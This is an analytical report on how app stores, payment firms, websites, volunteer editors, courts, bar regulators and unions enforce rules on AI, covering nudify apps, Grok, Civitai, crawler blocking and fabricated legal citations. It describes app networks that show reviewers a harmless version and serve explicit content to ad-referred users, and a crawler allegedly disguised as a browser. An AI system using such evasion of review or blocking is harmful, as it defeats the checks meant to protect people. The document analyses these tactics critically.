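The publisher of an open-weight model cannot switch off a copy, but people who want to make money from that copy usually need other companies. An app needs a place in Apple's or Google's store, and a paid website needs a company to process card payments. App stores and payment processors can enforce a rule on AI by refusing to serve people who break it. They rarely need a court to do this, just as a model provider rarely needs one to close an account, and anyone who objects has to sue.

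The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defined gatekeepers as private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He argued that relying on them works only if they can and will prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers. App stores are well placed to prevent misuse because removing an app blocks all new downloads from the store. But they take up to 30 percent of what users pay inside apps, so they lose money when they remove apps that bring in those payments.

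### App store rules against "nudify" apps

"Nudify" apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo into a fake nude of the person in it. Apple's and Google's app stores both prohibited them before 2026. Google's rules named apps that "claim to undress people", including those labelled as pranks, and its *AI-Generated Content* policy requires developers to prevent their apps from generating prohibited material. Apple relied on a general ban on "overtly sexual or pornographic material". The *App Review Guidelines* also let Apple reject anything over the line, a standard the company explains by quoting a judge: "I'll know it when I see it".

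Three 2026 studies tested whether the stores applied these rules. For *Broken Promises*, published in January, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group that investigates technology companies, searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and tried the apps on AI-generated photos of fictional women. In April, for *Dangerous by Design*, it tested the top ten results for each of seven search terms. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested 155 apps that put one person's face on another's body.

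| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| January: apps found that could undress women | 47 | 55 |
| Apps removed after the January report | 27 or 28 | 31 |
| April: top search results that could undress women | 18 of 46 | 20 of 49 |
| Apps removed after the April report | 15 | 7 |
| May: face swap apps with no safeguard against nude images | 80% | 59% |

The samples differ, so the table cannot show whether the problem grew. The April figures come from searches for terms like "deepnude" and do not describe the average app. But the stores removed apps each time someone gave them a list, and more turned up in the next search. The stores seem to punish breaches fairly reliably once a journalist or campaigner reports them, but to miss many that nobody reports. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such apps they rejected before publication. In April, Apple was also selling ads for nudify apps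 that appeared at the top of some search results.

The wording of the rules explains part of the gap. Google's clause covers apps that claim to undress people, and Daffalla and colleagues found no face swap app that described itself that way. Their testers did not try to get around filters, so a determined user would probably succeed with more apps. Most of the developers' own terms did not specifically prohibit this use either, and a prohibition did not always prevent it. DreamFace, a video app, banned sexually explicit content in its terms but still produced a video of a test figure dancing topless.

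By April, DreamFace and one other app from the January list no longer produced nudes, though they still put women in bikinis. Developers therefore respond when a store or a reporter contacts them.

### The Grok case

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot Grok would undress women in photos posted there. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They pointed out that the companies had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration officers after the Trump administration objected, as iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* recounts.

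Neither store removed X or Grok. Apple later told the senators in a letter that it had privately threatened to remove Grok. In the letter, quoted in MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026), Apple said it had decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but had rejected Grok's update and demanded further changes. It accepted a later version. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app in April, the app did not undress the women in the test photos.

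The threat probably helped, but it was not the only pressure. British, European and Californian authorities had opened investigations in the same weeks, and Indonesia had blocked Grok. Apple also had leverage only over the app. In the April test, a separate chat app that sent its requests to Grok produced a topless image. Its developer said he had not known that Grok could do that, and tightened his settings. In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns Grok's developer, over sexualised images, according to a campaigner's opinion piece, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026).

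Apple had also let some smaller developers fix their apps in January, so its warning to Grok was not special treatment. The senators' complaint about unequal speed is harder to rebut.

### Apps that hide from reviewers

In July, the San Francisco City Attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about eight nudifying apps in Apple's store and five in Google's, and Apple removed several (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). In August, Aquino (2026) described Google's approach in *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*. Google tests apps repeatedly after approval and cuts off advertising and payments to those it removes for such content. It also punishes apps that advertise nudifying on any platform, even if they cannot do it, which is easier than testing what each app can do.

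On 16 October Apple named AI-generated intimate images in its App Store rules for the first time. Apps must now actively prevent and remove such images, according to *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes* (Rechsteiner, 2026). A second new rule covers apps that disguise their purpose during review, with penalties that include expulsion from Apple's developer programme.

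About two weeks later, the magazine *Wired* described a network of more than 400 connected apps and websites, many of them posing as language courses or fitness coaches. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the magazine's account of how they worked. Each newly installed app sent a few details about the user to a server, which decided whether to show the harmless version or the explicit one. Arriving through an advertisement on Meta's platforms appeared to trigger the explicit version, so a reviewer who opened the app directly would see the harmless one.

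A store could defend against this by clicking the same advertisements on ordinary phones and installing the apps, so Tsai is too pessimistic in doubting that any review can work. But expulsion is a weak threat to a network that at times published dozens of apps a week. Apple closed 193,000 developer accounts in the previous year, according to Rijo (2026), in *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery*, but that total covers every kind of offence and does not show how many of those developers came back.

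Apple can more easily enforce rules when a reviewer can see the violation by using the app. For example, an app must explain what personal data it sends to an outside AI service and ask permission first, and a reviewer can see if the consent screen is missing. In a post on Apple's forum, *iOS App Review*, a developer complained that Apple kept rejecting an app for breaking this rule despite every improvement.

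### Payment companies and Civitai

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks and processors that handle merchants' payments. A processor that breaks these rules can face penalties, so it has good reason to drop a risky merchant early.

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, depended on such a processor. It hosted many small add-on files that let an image model reproduce a particular person's face. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 percent of the models depicted women.

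In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. Its card processor dropped it anyway in May. Days later, the site banned models and images of real people, telling users that it had to do so to continue talks with specialist payment companies. New laws on intimate images contributed to this second ban. Civitai had not made these changes despite years of criticism, but a threat to its income led it to make them within a few weeks.

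In July the news site 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. That is far fewer than 35,000, so the ban probably made such models harder to find, though nobody has counted the copies in private groups or on smaller sites. The ban also covered harmless portraits, because Civitai banned models of real people whatever their purpose. A company trying to satisfy a nervous payment processor has little reason to separate harmless models from harmful ones.

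### Stack Overflow

Some hosts leave enforcement to volunteers. On 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the moderators of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT because people were posting thousands that looked right but were often wrong. Kabir and colleagues (2024) confirmed the quality problem in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, finding incorrect information in 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to 517 of the site's questions. Models have improved greatly since, which weakens that reason for the ban.

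Stack Overflow's moderators looked for AI-written answers by checking for telltale wording and for accounts that suddenly produced long answers on many subjects. They deleted the answers and suspended the users. In May 2023 the company that owns the site told them to stop acting on most such evidence, arguing that they were suspending innocent people. Many moderators went on strike in June, and the two sides reached an agreement in August. Neither side could prove its case, because nobody knew which answers a model had written. The dispute also showed a weakness of volunteer enforcement, which is that a site's owner can overrule the volunteers.

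No study has cleanly separated the effect of Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers from the effect of ChatGPT itself. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 percent relative to the other sites. A ban may keep bad answers off the site, but it doesn't give people a reason to ask questions there.

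### Wikipedia

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes about a week of public discussion, but a model can write one in a minute. In August 2025, editors of the English edition let administrators delete AI-written pages without discussion if the pages show signs that nobody checked them, such as a sentence addressed to the person who prompted the model or references to works that do not exist. These signs are much better evidence than an AI detector's score, because an editor can look up a reference and the author can respond by producing the source.

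In March 2026 the editors went further and prohibited the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. The ban exempts translation and light copyediting of one's own text, provided that a person checks the result. Under the policy, style alone does not justify a sanction, because some people naturally write like a model. Volunteers maintain a public list of typical signs of model-written text, which helps new reviewers but also anyone who wants to remove those signs.

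For *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) ran AI detectors on English articles created in August 2024, before these rules existed. They set the detectors to flag 1 percent of articles written before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5 percent of the new articles, which suggests that at least 4 percent were AI-generated.

A later check suggests that the quick deletion rule misses many articles with faulty citations. Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains students to edit Wikipedia, reported in January 2026 that a detector had flagged 178 of 3,078 articles created through its courses since 2022. Only 7 percent of the flagged articles had invented references, but more than two-thirds had sentences citing a real source that did not support them. Finding that error means reading the source, which takes far longer than spotting a fake title.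 Because the quick rule only works on careless authors, enforcing the broader ban depends on editors who have hours to check sources.

### Why crawlers can ignore robots.txt

AI companies collect web pages with automatic programs called crawlers. The traditional way for a website owner to refuse them is robots.txt, a text file that Martijn Koster proposed in 1994. The owner puts the file at the top level of the site, names a crawler and lists what it should not fetch. These two lines ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off the whole site: `User-agent: GPTBot`, then `Disallow: /`.

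A well-behaved crawler first downloads a site's robots.txt file and follows its rules, but the web server does not check this and will send a disallowed page to any crawler that requests it. The technical standard, adopted in 2022, warns that these rules are not a form of access authorisation. Search engines mostly complied because they needed good relations with sites, and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. An AI company that answers a user's question directly sends fewer visitors, so both sides have less to lose if relations break down.

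Many website owners now use robots.txt to restrict AI companies' crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains used in AI training data. In a single year, owners fully restricted more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained and important sources in one widely used dataset.

Compliance with robots.txt is patchy. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, reported that AI bots ignored the file in 3.3 percent of their requests in the last quarter of 2024 and about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a remedy. Its figures count requests, so one busy crawler can change them a lot. They also include pages fetched because a user asked about them, and some AI companies think robots.txt should not govern those fetches.

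In an independent experiment reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt file on their institution's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots that hide their identity presumably comply even less, and they are the hardest to count.

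### Blocking crawlers at the network

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can block a crawler before it reaches a site. It recognises crawlers by their declared names, network addresses and behaviour. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and tested a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page. This enforcement works without the cooperation of a crawler's operator, as long as Cloudflare can recognise the crawler.

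In August 2025 Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawler. Cloudflare's engineers had set up new, unlisted websites that prohibited all bots, then asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another visitor arrived posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same prohibition. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with another company's, and that fetching a page for a user differs from crawling. Regardless of who was right about the traffic, testing with an unlisted page is an easy way to detect a breach.

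Blocking AI bots can also reduce a site's own traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, estimated that large news publishers that blocked AI bots lost 23 percent of their total traffic and 14 percent of their human visitors, compared with publishers that did not. The comparison may not account for other changes these publishers made at the same time, but it gives site owners a reason to try a block on part of a site first.

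### What courts have said about scraping

Website owners also prohibit scraping, the automated copying of pages, in their terms of service. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a suit against a company that sells data scraped from public websites, Judge Alsup ruled that copyright law preempted X's claims and that X had not plausibly alleged harm to its servers. Another California judge held that year that Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. A site that wants to rely on its terms therefore has reason to require an account to view its pages, although the decision in *Reddit v. Anthropic* has since given publishers of open pages more hope.

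Website owners have also invoked the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. In Ziff Davis's case against OpenAI, a federal court in New York ruled in December 2025 that robots.txt is not such a measure, comparing it to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass. A network block is more likely to qualify because it withholds the page. In the EU, a machine-readable refusal can have legal force under copyright law, so robots.txt may carry more weight there.

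### Power without a public mandate

Unelected app stores and payment companies can shut down a lawful business. 9to5Mac noted that critics objected to Apple's use of its "objectionable content" policy to remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting immigration officers. Vague rules let a store remove abusive apps quickly, but they also let it remove apps that a government dislikes.

Payment companies are even harder to challenge, because the business they affect may never learn who made the decision, which is an example of Black's problem of "many hands". In July 2025 Valve removed some sexual games from its store, Steam, after pressure from payment companies. Mastercard denied having evaluated any game. Valve replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule on transactions that damage Mastercard's brand, and that Mastercard had not answered Valve directly.

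Defenders of gatekeepers reply that victims of fake nudes cannot wait for a lawsuit, but how fast gatekeepers act depends on their incentives. A 2024 audit of X, described in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), found that reports of nonconsensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright reports about such images led to quick removals. Copyright law gives platforms a strong reason to act on a notice. A clear legal duty would answer both objections by giving platforms a mandate and a reason to act quickly. EU law already goes some way by requiring large platforms to explain removals and hear complaints.

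A second reply is that developers can appeal and go elsewhere. Both app stores accept appeals, though Aquino warns that appeals involving generative AI may take longer. Android users can install apps from other sources, but in most countries iPhone users have few other sources. The objection is weakest against a narrow, published ban on conduct that is already illegal, and strongest against a payment processor's private judgment about what damages a brand. It barely applies to Wikipedia, where the editors who must follow the rules debate them in public.

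### Answers to the five questions

| | App stores and payment companies | Stack Overflow and Wikipedia | Websites that refuse crawlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind, and what does exit cost? | Developers and merchants. Exit is ruinous for an established business and cheap for a network of disposable apps. | Contributors. A regular loses a reputation, a newcomer almost nothing. | Crawler operators, who can get much of the same content elsewhere. |
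| Can anyone see a breach? | Often, by testing the app as a user would. Apps that hide features from reviewers defeat a single check. | Fake references, yes. Careful AI text, mostly no. | Server logs show bots that give their names. Disguised ones need traps. |
| What sanction follows, and how often? | Removal, usually after an outside report. Large developers may get private warnings. | Deletion, then suspension or a block for repeat offenders. | None from robots.txt. A network block refuses every request it recognises. |
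| Can the accused appeal? | Yes at the stores. Payment companies may not even name who decided. | Yes, to other volunteers, often in public. | Operators can ask the site or Cloudflare to let them in. |
| Did conduct change? | Yes at Grok and Civitai, with legal pressure on both. The supply of nudify apps continued. | Unmeasured. | Robots.txt stops some crawlers, and fewer as instructions get stricter. |

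Wikipedia is the best place to fill the gap in the last row. Its language editions adopt rules at different times, and it keeps a dated record of every version of every article. Researchers could run the same AI-text detector on new articles in editions with and without a quick deletion rule, before and after August 2025, and check a sample of the citations by hand. They would have to include deleted pages, which only administrators can normally see, or the rule would look more effective at discouraging AI articles than it is.

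## Holding professionals to rules on AI use

A licensed profession can bar a person from the work entirely, which is the strongest sanction of any private rule maker. An app store can ruin a business, but the owner can still work in the same trade. The profession's power depends on a legal monopoly, because a disbarred lawyer could keep selling legal advice if anyone were allowed to sell it. The Nebraska Supreme Court, for example, treats giving legal advice as the practice of law and restricts it to lawyers, with the stated aim of protecting the public from harm by nonlawyers.

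The profession's share of this power varies by jurisdiction. State supreme courts license and discipline American lawyers, so the state has final authority, although lawyers do much of the drafting and investigating. In Ontario, a law society governed largely by elected lawyers disciplines its members under a provincial statute. English solicitors and barristers answer to regulators that work under an act of Parliament.

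### What the American Bar Association requires

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary organisation and cannot discipline anyone. It writes model rules of conduct, which state courts adopt with changes, and its ethics committee publishes opinions on what the rules mean. Lawyers in a malpractice suit may cite such an opinion as evidence of negligence. In Formal Opinion 512, issued on 29 July 2024, the committee applied the rules to generative AI.

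Lawyers must reasonably understand what any AI tool they use can and cannot do, but they do not have to become AI experts. Before they enter a client's information, they must assess who might see it. Some tools learn from what users type, so one client's secrets could appear in an answer to somebody else. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before putting client information into such a tool, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

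The amount of checking AI output needs depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must check every citation they file in court and correct any errors. Firm managers must set clear policies on AI use.

Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they spend. If a motion that used to take ten hours at $300 an hour now takes 15 minutes of instructing a model and three hours of reviewing the draft, the bill falls from $3,000 to $975. Charging the old price as a flat fee may also be unreasonable if the tool did most of the work. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomes the opinion overall but argues that its position on fees is misguided. A lawyer who has to pass the whole saving on to the client does have less reason to adopt a tool that would make legal help cheaper.

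Only the duty to check citations is easy to enforce, because anyone can look up a case cited in a public filing. A client will rarely learn that a lawyer pasted a confidential contract into a chatbot or billed ten hours for three hours' work.

### What state bars and English regulators have added

Bar regulators in several states, including California, Florida and New York, have issued their own AI guidance, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*. Texas's ethics committee followed in February 2025. Most of this guidance applies lawyers' existing duties to their use of AI.

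Courts have been more willing to add procedures. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that one state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate on AI use with every filing but decided against it. A certificate makes lawyers think before signing, but they already vouch for whatever they sign.

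In England, the High Court dealt with two cases together in June 2025. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of a solicitor's 45 citations were to invented cases, which his client had found using AI. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that guidance alone was not enough. The problem has since reached the state's own lawyers. In November 2026, two High Court judges called a crown prosecutor's explanation for citing an imaginary case "unsatisfactory", in a Guardian report quoted by guestposter (2026), in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

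The Solicitors Regulation Authority has also used its power to permit AI use. In May 2025 it authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The system may not propose case law, the area where models are most likely to produce false information, and named solicitors are accountable for its work.

### From a divorce appeal to a suspended licence

On 31 July 2025 Greg Lake, a lawyer in Omaha, Nebraska, filed a brief for a client who was appealing a divorce decree. Within four weeks the opposing lawyer asked the court to strike the brief because it cited cases that did not exist and attributed invented quotations to real cases. Lake asked to file a corrected version. He blamed a cracked computer screen and careless copying from a legal database, and denied relying on AI.

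In *Prososki v. Regan*, heard in February 2026 and decided on 20 March, the Nebraska Supreme Court struck the brief filed by the appellant's lawyer, Lake, and dismissed the appeal because of Lake's mistakes. It also referred Lake to the Counsel for Discipline, the official who investigates lawyers. The court listed 20 faulty authorities, including four fictitious cases. Lake had cited one of the four five times, and a search of the court's free online library would have shown that it did not exist.

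The judges held that existing rules on honesty, competence and diligence covered citing fictitious authority whether or not AI had written the brief, and they did not decide whether it had. Rule makers elsewhere should copy this approach because it removes the need to prove AI use.

Lake then admitted in an affidavit that he had used AI. In April local television reported that the chief justice had suspended him until further notice, according to Vaquill AI's *Nebraska AI License Suspension* (2026), a post by a company that sells legal data. The suspension is temporary. In a full Nebraska disciplinary case, the Counsel for Discipline files formal charges, and a referee hears the evidence and recommends a penalty. Either side can then object to the Supreme Court, as the Counsel did in the Nebraska Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Counsel for Discipline v. Seyler* after the referee proposed only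 a public reprimand.

### Court fines and professional discipline

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known record of court cases involving material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an entry normally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The total is therefore not a count of sanctions, nor is it a count of lawyers, since many of those people had no lawyer.

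Vaquill AI (2026) analysed the version of 10 October, which had 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Among the entries involving lawyers:

| Outcome | Entries | Share of 587 |
|---|---|---|
| A payment of more than $1 | 158 | 27% |
| A payment of $5,000 or more | 69 | 12% |
| Marked as a professional sanction | 116 | 20% |

The rows overlap, and payments include the other side's legal fees as well as fines. The median payment was $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case where the court described a partial correction as a coverup.

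Unlike a fine, which ends with the lawsuit, discipline affects all of a lawyer's clients. Some judges also bar lawyers from their own court, though those lawyers can still work in other courts. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Georgia's top court also suspended a prosecutor from practice before it after she cited fictitious cases in a murder appeal, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*.

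Lying about an AI error often brings a heavier penalty than the error itself. In 2023, Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served. He had found the false citations before a hearing, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error set a baseline for the sanction, which often changed with the lawyer's candour, delay or blame-shifting. A sanction that depends on candour encourages lawyers to correct the record quickly, before a judge relies on a case that doesn't exist.

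Penalties also depend heavily on the judge. In November 2026, a federal magistrate in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules with AI-generated citations. The magistrate fined two of them $3,000 but spared the local lawyer, who had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals panel that only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions.

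### Whether cases fell as sanctions rose

Sanctions became heavier in early 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* describes a $30,000 fine that the Sixth Circuit imposed in March, reportedly the largest by a federal appeals court for invented citations, and the Oregon penalties, which became public the same month. Charlotin's case count then fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had logged only 117 for the fourth.

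There are three reasons to doubt that this is the deterrent effect it appears to be. The first is that courts rule months after lawyers file, and the Nebraska ruling came almost eight months after the brief. Many of the second quarter's decisions must therefore concern filings made before the March penalties.

The counts for recent quarters are also incomplete. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The current total minus the four 2026 figures is about 944, so Charlotin must have found some 230 of the pre-2026 decisions later. Late additions of that size could erase much of the fall between the first quarter and the third.

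The third reason, and Charlotin's main explanation, is that the tools improved. This fits with AI use rising while cases fell. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates at law firms had used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Better models also help people who represent themselves, whom no bar can discipline.

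Earlier sanctions had little visible effect. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first widely reported case. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 that year to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting*, a Bloomberg Government opinion piece, blames uneven punishment and asks Congress to make the federal courts report every AI sanction, which would at least supply the missing data.

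The deterrence formula helps explain why fines did so little. If a lawyer values the time needed to check a brief at $600, a $3,000 fine outweighs the saving only when the chance of paying it is above 20 percent. A suspension that costs $150,000 in lost income outweighs it when the chance is above 0.4 percent. Nobody knows the real chance of either penalty. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a firm that sells software to lawyers, estimates one documented case of AI hallucination per 41,000 American court cases. Most of those 41,000 probably contained no false citation, so the estimate doesn't measure the risk for a lawyer who files one. The formula also assumes that people weigh the risk. Lawyers who believe their citations are real don't, so a reminder or an automatic citation check at filing may do more good than a larger fine.

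Such checks will catch fewer errors as the types of error change. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. A judge has to read the real case to notice that a lawyer has misdescribed it. Charlotin's count may therefore have fallen partly because courts are detecting fewer of the errors.

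### Doctors and the Utah pilot

The Federation of State Medical Boards, like the ABA, advises licensing bodies but cannot discipline anyone. In guidance from 2024, it told doctors that they remain responsible when they use AI and must apply their own judgment to its output. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' organisation, accepts that doctors are responsible when they use AI tools that assist them. But it wants developers to be liable when autonomous systems fail, because developers are better placed to prevent those failures.

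Medical boards have a harder time than courts detecting violations of AI rules. Patients usually can't tell whether a model influenced a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis doesn't prove that the doctor failed to check the model's output. Boards normally act after a complaint, so they will mostly see cases where someone was hurt.

Utah has begun to let AI do some work previously reserved for licensed clinicians. On 5 October 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported that month. The company says this is a first in the United States. Utah had already allowed another firm's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and oversight loosens in stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the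 first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

The pilot shows that the state controls who may prescribe. Doctors' organisations can object, but the state gave doctors their exclusive right to prescribe and can share it with others. The staged design is sensible because it loosens oversight as experience accumulates, though the numbers are small. If doctors found no serious error among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. That may be tolerable for acne creams, but would not be for drugs with dangerous side effects.

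Discipline also works differently here because software, unlike a doctor who fears losing a career, has no personal reason to be careful. Utah can hurt the company by ending the pilot, but a company with other products can survive that more easily than a doctor can survive losing a licence.

### AI terms in Hollywood contracts

Workers without a licence can get binding rules on AI by bargaining for them. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and its settlement limited how studios could use AI. A studio cannot credit a model as a writer. It also cannot treat a model's output as source material, which would reduce the pay and credit of the person who rewrites it. It cannot force writers to use AI, and it must tell them when material it gives them came from a model. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

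The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days the same year. Its contract requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital replica and give a reasonably specific description of how they will use it. If a replica stands in for an actor on a production that employed them, the studio must pay for the days the actor would have worked. Before using a wholly synthetic performer in place of an actor, studios must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

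Both contracts expired in 2026, the writers' on 1 May and the actors' on 30 June, which reopened the AI terms after three years. Before the talks, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators raised the idea of making studios pay the union for using synthetic performers. People nicknamed it the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character. Such a charge would be easier to enforce than a consent rule where no real actor exists to give consent.

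The union enforces the contract by filing a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer broke it. If the two sides cannot settle, an arbitrator decides, and a federal court can enforce the decision. In late 2025, for example, an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract with its journalists' union by introducing AI tools without the agreed notice and human oversight. One of the tools had published live summaries of political events.

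A grievance requires someone to notice the breach. Journalists could see Politico's AI summaries on its website, but a screenwriter may not know that a studio executive's notes came from a model. The writer depends on the studio to disclose it. The guild also cannot bring a grievance against an AI developer that trains on scripts but never signed the contract. In 2023 it could only reserve its right to argue that such training was unlawful.

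### Societies that members can leave

The ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international computing society, calls for extraordinary care in identifying the risks of machine learning systems. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but programmers don't need to be members to get a job, and few employers would notice an expulsion. The engineers' society IEEE has the same weakness, although some of its members also hold a state licence they could lose.

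The best evidence on the ACM's code is a 2018 experiment in which Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical decisions about software. Telling some of them to consider the code made no detectable difference to their answers. The decisions were hypothetical, so the experiment cannot show what people do at work, but it offers no support for the idea that reading a code is enough to change decisions.

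The United States briefly tried licensing software engineers. The national council of engineering examiners introduced an exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because hardly anyone took it. Most software work is open to everyone, so a licence gave its holder little advantage. A computing society's code could have the force of a bar association's only if the state reserved some work for the society's members, and few governments have wanted to do that for a field that changes so quickly.

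### Whether the rules protect the public or incomes

Critics of the professions argue that rules against unlicensed practice mainly keep out competition. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensed American workers earned about 18 percent more than similar unlicensed workers, though later estimates are smaller. AI strengthens this criticism because it could give cheap advice to people who now get none. Hicks points out that people often represent themselves because they cannot get a lawyer. Self-represented people account for 64 percent of the 100 suspected or confirmed cases in Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, and lawyers for 18 percent.

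Defenders can cite the same figures, which show what happens when people rely on a model with nobody to check its output. But the high share of self-represented people does not prove that they make mistakes more often, because nobody knows how many of them use AI without making any.

The charge that these rules protect professionals' incomes fits some rules much better than others. The ABA's fee guidance costs lawyers money, and the duty to check citations protects courts and clients whoever does the work. A ban on AI advice in areas where most people cannot afford a lawyer is harder to defend. Garfield and the Utah pilot suggest that it is better to open a narrow task to AI, name someone responsible for it and watch the results. The Hollywood terms protect incomes openly, as union contracts are meant to, and the studios agreed to them. Professions that claim to act for the public need a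 stronger justification, and antitrust law limits the rules they can adopt.

### Answers to the five questions

1. Professional rules bind licence holders, for whom exit means giving up their living. Members of a voluntary society can resign at almost no cost. Union terms bind the companies that signed, and self-represented litigants, who produce most false citations on record, are outside professional discipline altogether.

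2. An invented case is easy to detect, but a subtle misstatement of a real one takes expert reading. Breaches of confidentiality, inflated bills and a doctor's unthinking reliance on a model mostly stay hidden.

3. Fines and warnings are more common than loss of the right to work. About a fifth of American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. Some discipline is also secret, since a Nebraska committee can issue a private reprimand, as the Nebraska Supreme Court's rules provide.

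4. Accused lawyers have better protection than anyone else subject to the private rules described so far, with formal charges, a hearing and review by the state's highest court. A temporary suspension can take effect before all of that. Under a union contract, an arbitrator hears both sides.

5. The fall in false-citation cases in 2026 is weak evidence that sanctions changed conduct, because the models improved at the same time. Researchers could separate the two by sorting cases by the date of filing and comparing lawyers with self-represented people. Better models help both groups, but only lawyers can lose a licence, so a larger fall among lawyers would suggest that discipline works. Lawyers' paid research tools may improve faster than free chatbots, so the comparison should also record which tool each person used. In most entries that field is blank or a guess.

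## Setting and policing AI rules at journals and conferences

Researchers don't need a licence, but universities hire and promote them largely on what they publish, so losing a publication in an important journal or conference can set back a career. Journals and conferences that set AI rules have to decide who may be an author, whether authors must disclose their use of AI, what reviewers may do with it, and what happens to people who break the rules.

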